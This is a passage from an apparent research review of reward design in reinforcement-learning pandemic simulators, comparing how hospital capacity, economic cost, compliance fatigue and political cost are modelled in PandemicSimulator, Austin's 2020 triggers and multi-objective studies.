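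The best real evidence on instability concerns indecision, a slightly different problem. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* quotes the UK inquiry's finding that Boris Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions in September and October 2020. The inquiry concluded that weak restrictions and this "oscillation" let the virus keep spreading and led to a four-week lockdown. The harm was extra infections, which the simulator can represent. A penalty for each change of stage would not have helped, because it slightly discourages even necessary changes.

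Evidence on declining compliance is limited, given how much it matters. The international study of pandemic fatigue found that people did tire of distancing, but a modeler can't work out from this how much compliance to subtract after, say, 30 days at stage 4. The pilot study for the Austin system, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, states that nobody can predict when or how much public fatigue will increase transmission, and assumes a constant effect. Trott and colleagues also assume a constant effect, but warn that a second period of strict rules may work less well than the first. Chen and Zilka leave out non-compliance, arguing that calibration can absorb it if it has no strong pattern over time. That argument doesn't cover fatigue, which makes compliance fall over time.

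Some models do let compliance vary. In Reymond and colleagues' model, compliance builds up gradually after a new measure begins but doesn't wear off. In *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025), a simulated individual learns how closely to follow the rules. It learned to comply fully under every reward that worked well, but some of those rewards included credit for complying, so this is weak evidence about real people.

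In PandemicSimulator, by contrast, compliance is fixed, so political cost never affects how residents behave. Austin's figures show how much this could matter. Yang and colleagues estimate that each infected person would infect about 4.7 others with no measures and no immunity. Red cuts this by 78.2 percent, to 1.02, and orange cuts it by 69.2 percent, to 1.45. If tired residents undid a tenth of red's effect, the cut would shrink to 70.4 percent and each infected person would infect 1.39 others, only slightly fewer than under orange. After five rounds of infection, new cases per round would be about five times the starting number, instead of 10 percent higher.

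In the testbed, the political penalty is the same whether or not the government will need the public's cooperation again in two months. Even a policy trained on the true reward may therefore use up public goodwill too early.

Because this feedback is missing, a program trained on the proxy also has no way to detect that its reward omits political cost. The test results and hospital numbers it receives don't change when political cost rises. A real government would at least see protests, or infections rising under unchanged rules.

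Real governments can also encourage cooperation in ways the simulated one can't. At a December hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a speaker defending the Treasury's record said that economic support had made a vital contribution to compliance. That account is self-interested, but people plausibly find it easier to stay home when someone replaces their wages. The simulated government has no money to spend, so it can't make restrictions less unpopular by compensating people.

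### Weights fitted to past decisions

Instead of choosing the weights by hand, researchers can infer them from what governments did. Trott and colleagues tried this for the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They score each state on a health index H, based on deaths, and an economic index E, based on output. The strictest possible policy gets H = 1 and E = 0, and a fully open state gets the reverse. The state's objective is

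F = αH + (1 − α)E

where α is the weight on health. To find α, they simulate the state's actual policy and note its H and E. They then assume that the best available compromises lie on a curve, E = (1 − H)ˣ, which passes through that point, and choose the α that makes the point the best one on the curve. This gives

α / (1 − α) = x(1 − H)ˣ⁻¹

If a state has H = 0.6 and E = 0.7, the curve passes through its point when x is about 0.39, and the formula gives an α of about 0.41. By this method, the state put slightly more weight on its economy than on health.

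Trott and colleagues used the fitted weights to train a policy for each state and one for the federal government, which could send payments to residents. The learned policies were stricter than the real ones early in the pandemic and relaxed sooner. They led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. The federal objective improved by 4.7 percent, and 33 of the 51 state-level objectives also improved. Most of the gain remained when the researchers changed how strongly restrictions affected unemployment and infections.

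The fitting procedure assumes that each state got the best result available given its values. The researchers' results make this hard to believe, since in 33 cases the learned policy scored better under the fitted weights. If a state acted late by mistake and many people died, the fitted weights make it look as if the state cared little about health. Trott and colleagues say that anyone using such a system for real decisions should state their priorities first rather than infer them afterwards.

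Fitting can also hide that the objective is missing a term. Suppose a governor delayed restrictions because a public backlash was likely. The objective contains only health and the economy, so fitting can account for the delay only by lowering the weight on health. A program trained with that weight would undervalue health even when no backlash was likely.

### A range of compromises

Reymond and colleagues criticize Kompella and colleagues for combining several goals with hand-tuned weights and producing a single policy. They prefer to show decision-makers the Pareto front, the set of plans that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. In the Austin comparison, the French triggers are not on the front because Austin's plan does better on both measures.

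A program applied to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown in May 2020 sets the share of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow each week. It aims to keep both hospital admissions and lost contacts low. A single neural network learns the whole range of compromises between these two goals. The user enters a target for each goal and the number of weeks left, and the network chooses restrictions to reach the targets. Each week, it subtracts the latest results from the targets and chooses again.

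The learned plans were better than almost all of 100 plans with fixed restrictions. For the same number of lost contacts, some learned plans prevented more than 20,000 hospital admissions. At one extreme of the front, concentrating only on hospital admissions meant more than 1,000 lost contacts per person over four months.

Some of the plans lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out. Hospital admissions were only starting to climb when the simulation ended on August 31, so the total stayed low even though a new wave had begun. This is a misspecified scope in Pan and colleagues' scheme, because the score covers too short a period. Reymond and colleagues noticed the problem by looking at the plans themselves, and they warn that a plan can match a decision-maker's stated preferences and still work badly.

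Chen and Zilka trained the same type of network on a national model with three goals: few infections, few deaths and low economic cost. When they asked for a balance, the network kept every measure below 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. When they asked only for a low economic cost, it imposed no restrictions, and infections and deaths were several times higher. They didn't calibrate the economic cost to real data, so their results can be used to rank plans by cost but not to estimate how much each would cost. Each run lasts only 50 days, which leaves out most long-term effects.

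A front is especially useful when a small change in the weights would lead to a very different plan. *The cost of myopic pandemic response* (Nowak, Nascimento de Lima and Vardavas, 2024) describes a model in which this happens. The best strategy depends on how costly distancing is relative to infection. Below a threshold, the government should keep infections very low until a vaccine arrives. Above it, the government should allow controlled spread until enough people are immune. The switch is abrupt, so a slightly wrong weight near the threshold can produce the wrong strategy. Nobody has checked whether the simulator's arbitrary weights are close to such a threshold.

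The method assumes that the researchers have listed every goal that matters and measured each one sensibly. Reymond and colleagues count lost contacts, so a missed lesson counts the same as a missed conversation in a bar if both involve the same number of people. If the list leaves out political backlash, two plans that look equally good on the Pareto front could provoke very different public reactions.

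### Fixed limits

With a limit on hospital patients, leaders don't have to decide how many days of lockdown are justified to prevent one hospitalization. Austin's leaders only had to agree that hospitals must not be overwhelmed and that restrictions should be as short as possible. Yang and colleagues say they chose these two goals because local, state and federal officials could all accept them, despite bitter disputes over restrictions. They therefore accounted for politics in choosing the objective rather than by adding a political term to it.

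Politics also affected how the city used the system. After the planners lowered the triggers in October 2020, the city didn't announce the change at once because it feared undermining public trust. It waited until admissions were rising, but left time to win support before the new triggers took effect. This is evidence that officials think the public wants to see a danger before it accepts stricter rules, as Pan and colleagues' political term assumes. But it shows only what officials expected, and the city delayed an announcement rather than the restrictions.

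Planners can easily enforce limits on actions, such as a minimum time between changes, but a limit on outcomes, such as hospital overflow, depends on the simulation being right. If people comply less than the planners assumed, the actual risk of a plan could be much higher than the calculated 2.7 percent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and rechecked their assumptions against new data every week.

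Planners also have to decide how strict the limit should be. Choosing a 99 percent guarantee instead of 95 percent would mean earlier or longer restrictions. They would still be trading lockdown days against overflow without stating the rate, even though a guarantee looks more objective than a penalty per patient.

### How close each term comes

| Term | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital capacity | Close in the 2020 reward, rough in the testbed | Austin had the same goal, but the testbed seems to penalize patients even when beds are free |
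| Economic cost | Rough | Stricter stages cost more, but the amounts are arbitrary and ignore fear and lasting damage |
| Changes of stage | Rough | Real planners also wanted stable rules, but nobody has measured what a change costs |
| Political cost | Rough in the true reward, absent from the proxy | Officials do worry about public support, but the size of the penalty has no empirical basis |
| Declining compliance | Absent | Residents obey 99 percent of the time, whatever the government does |
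| Deaths | Absent | They affect the score only indirectly, through the number of patients |
| Schooling | Absent | Closing the school costs only what its stage costs |
| Unequal burdens | Absent | One number covers the whole town |
| Other illness | Absent | The hospital has only COVID-19 patients |
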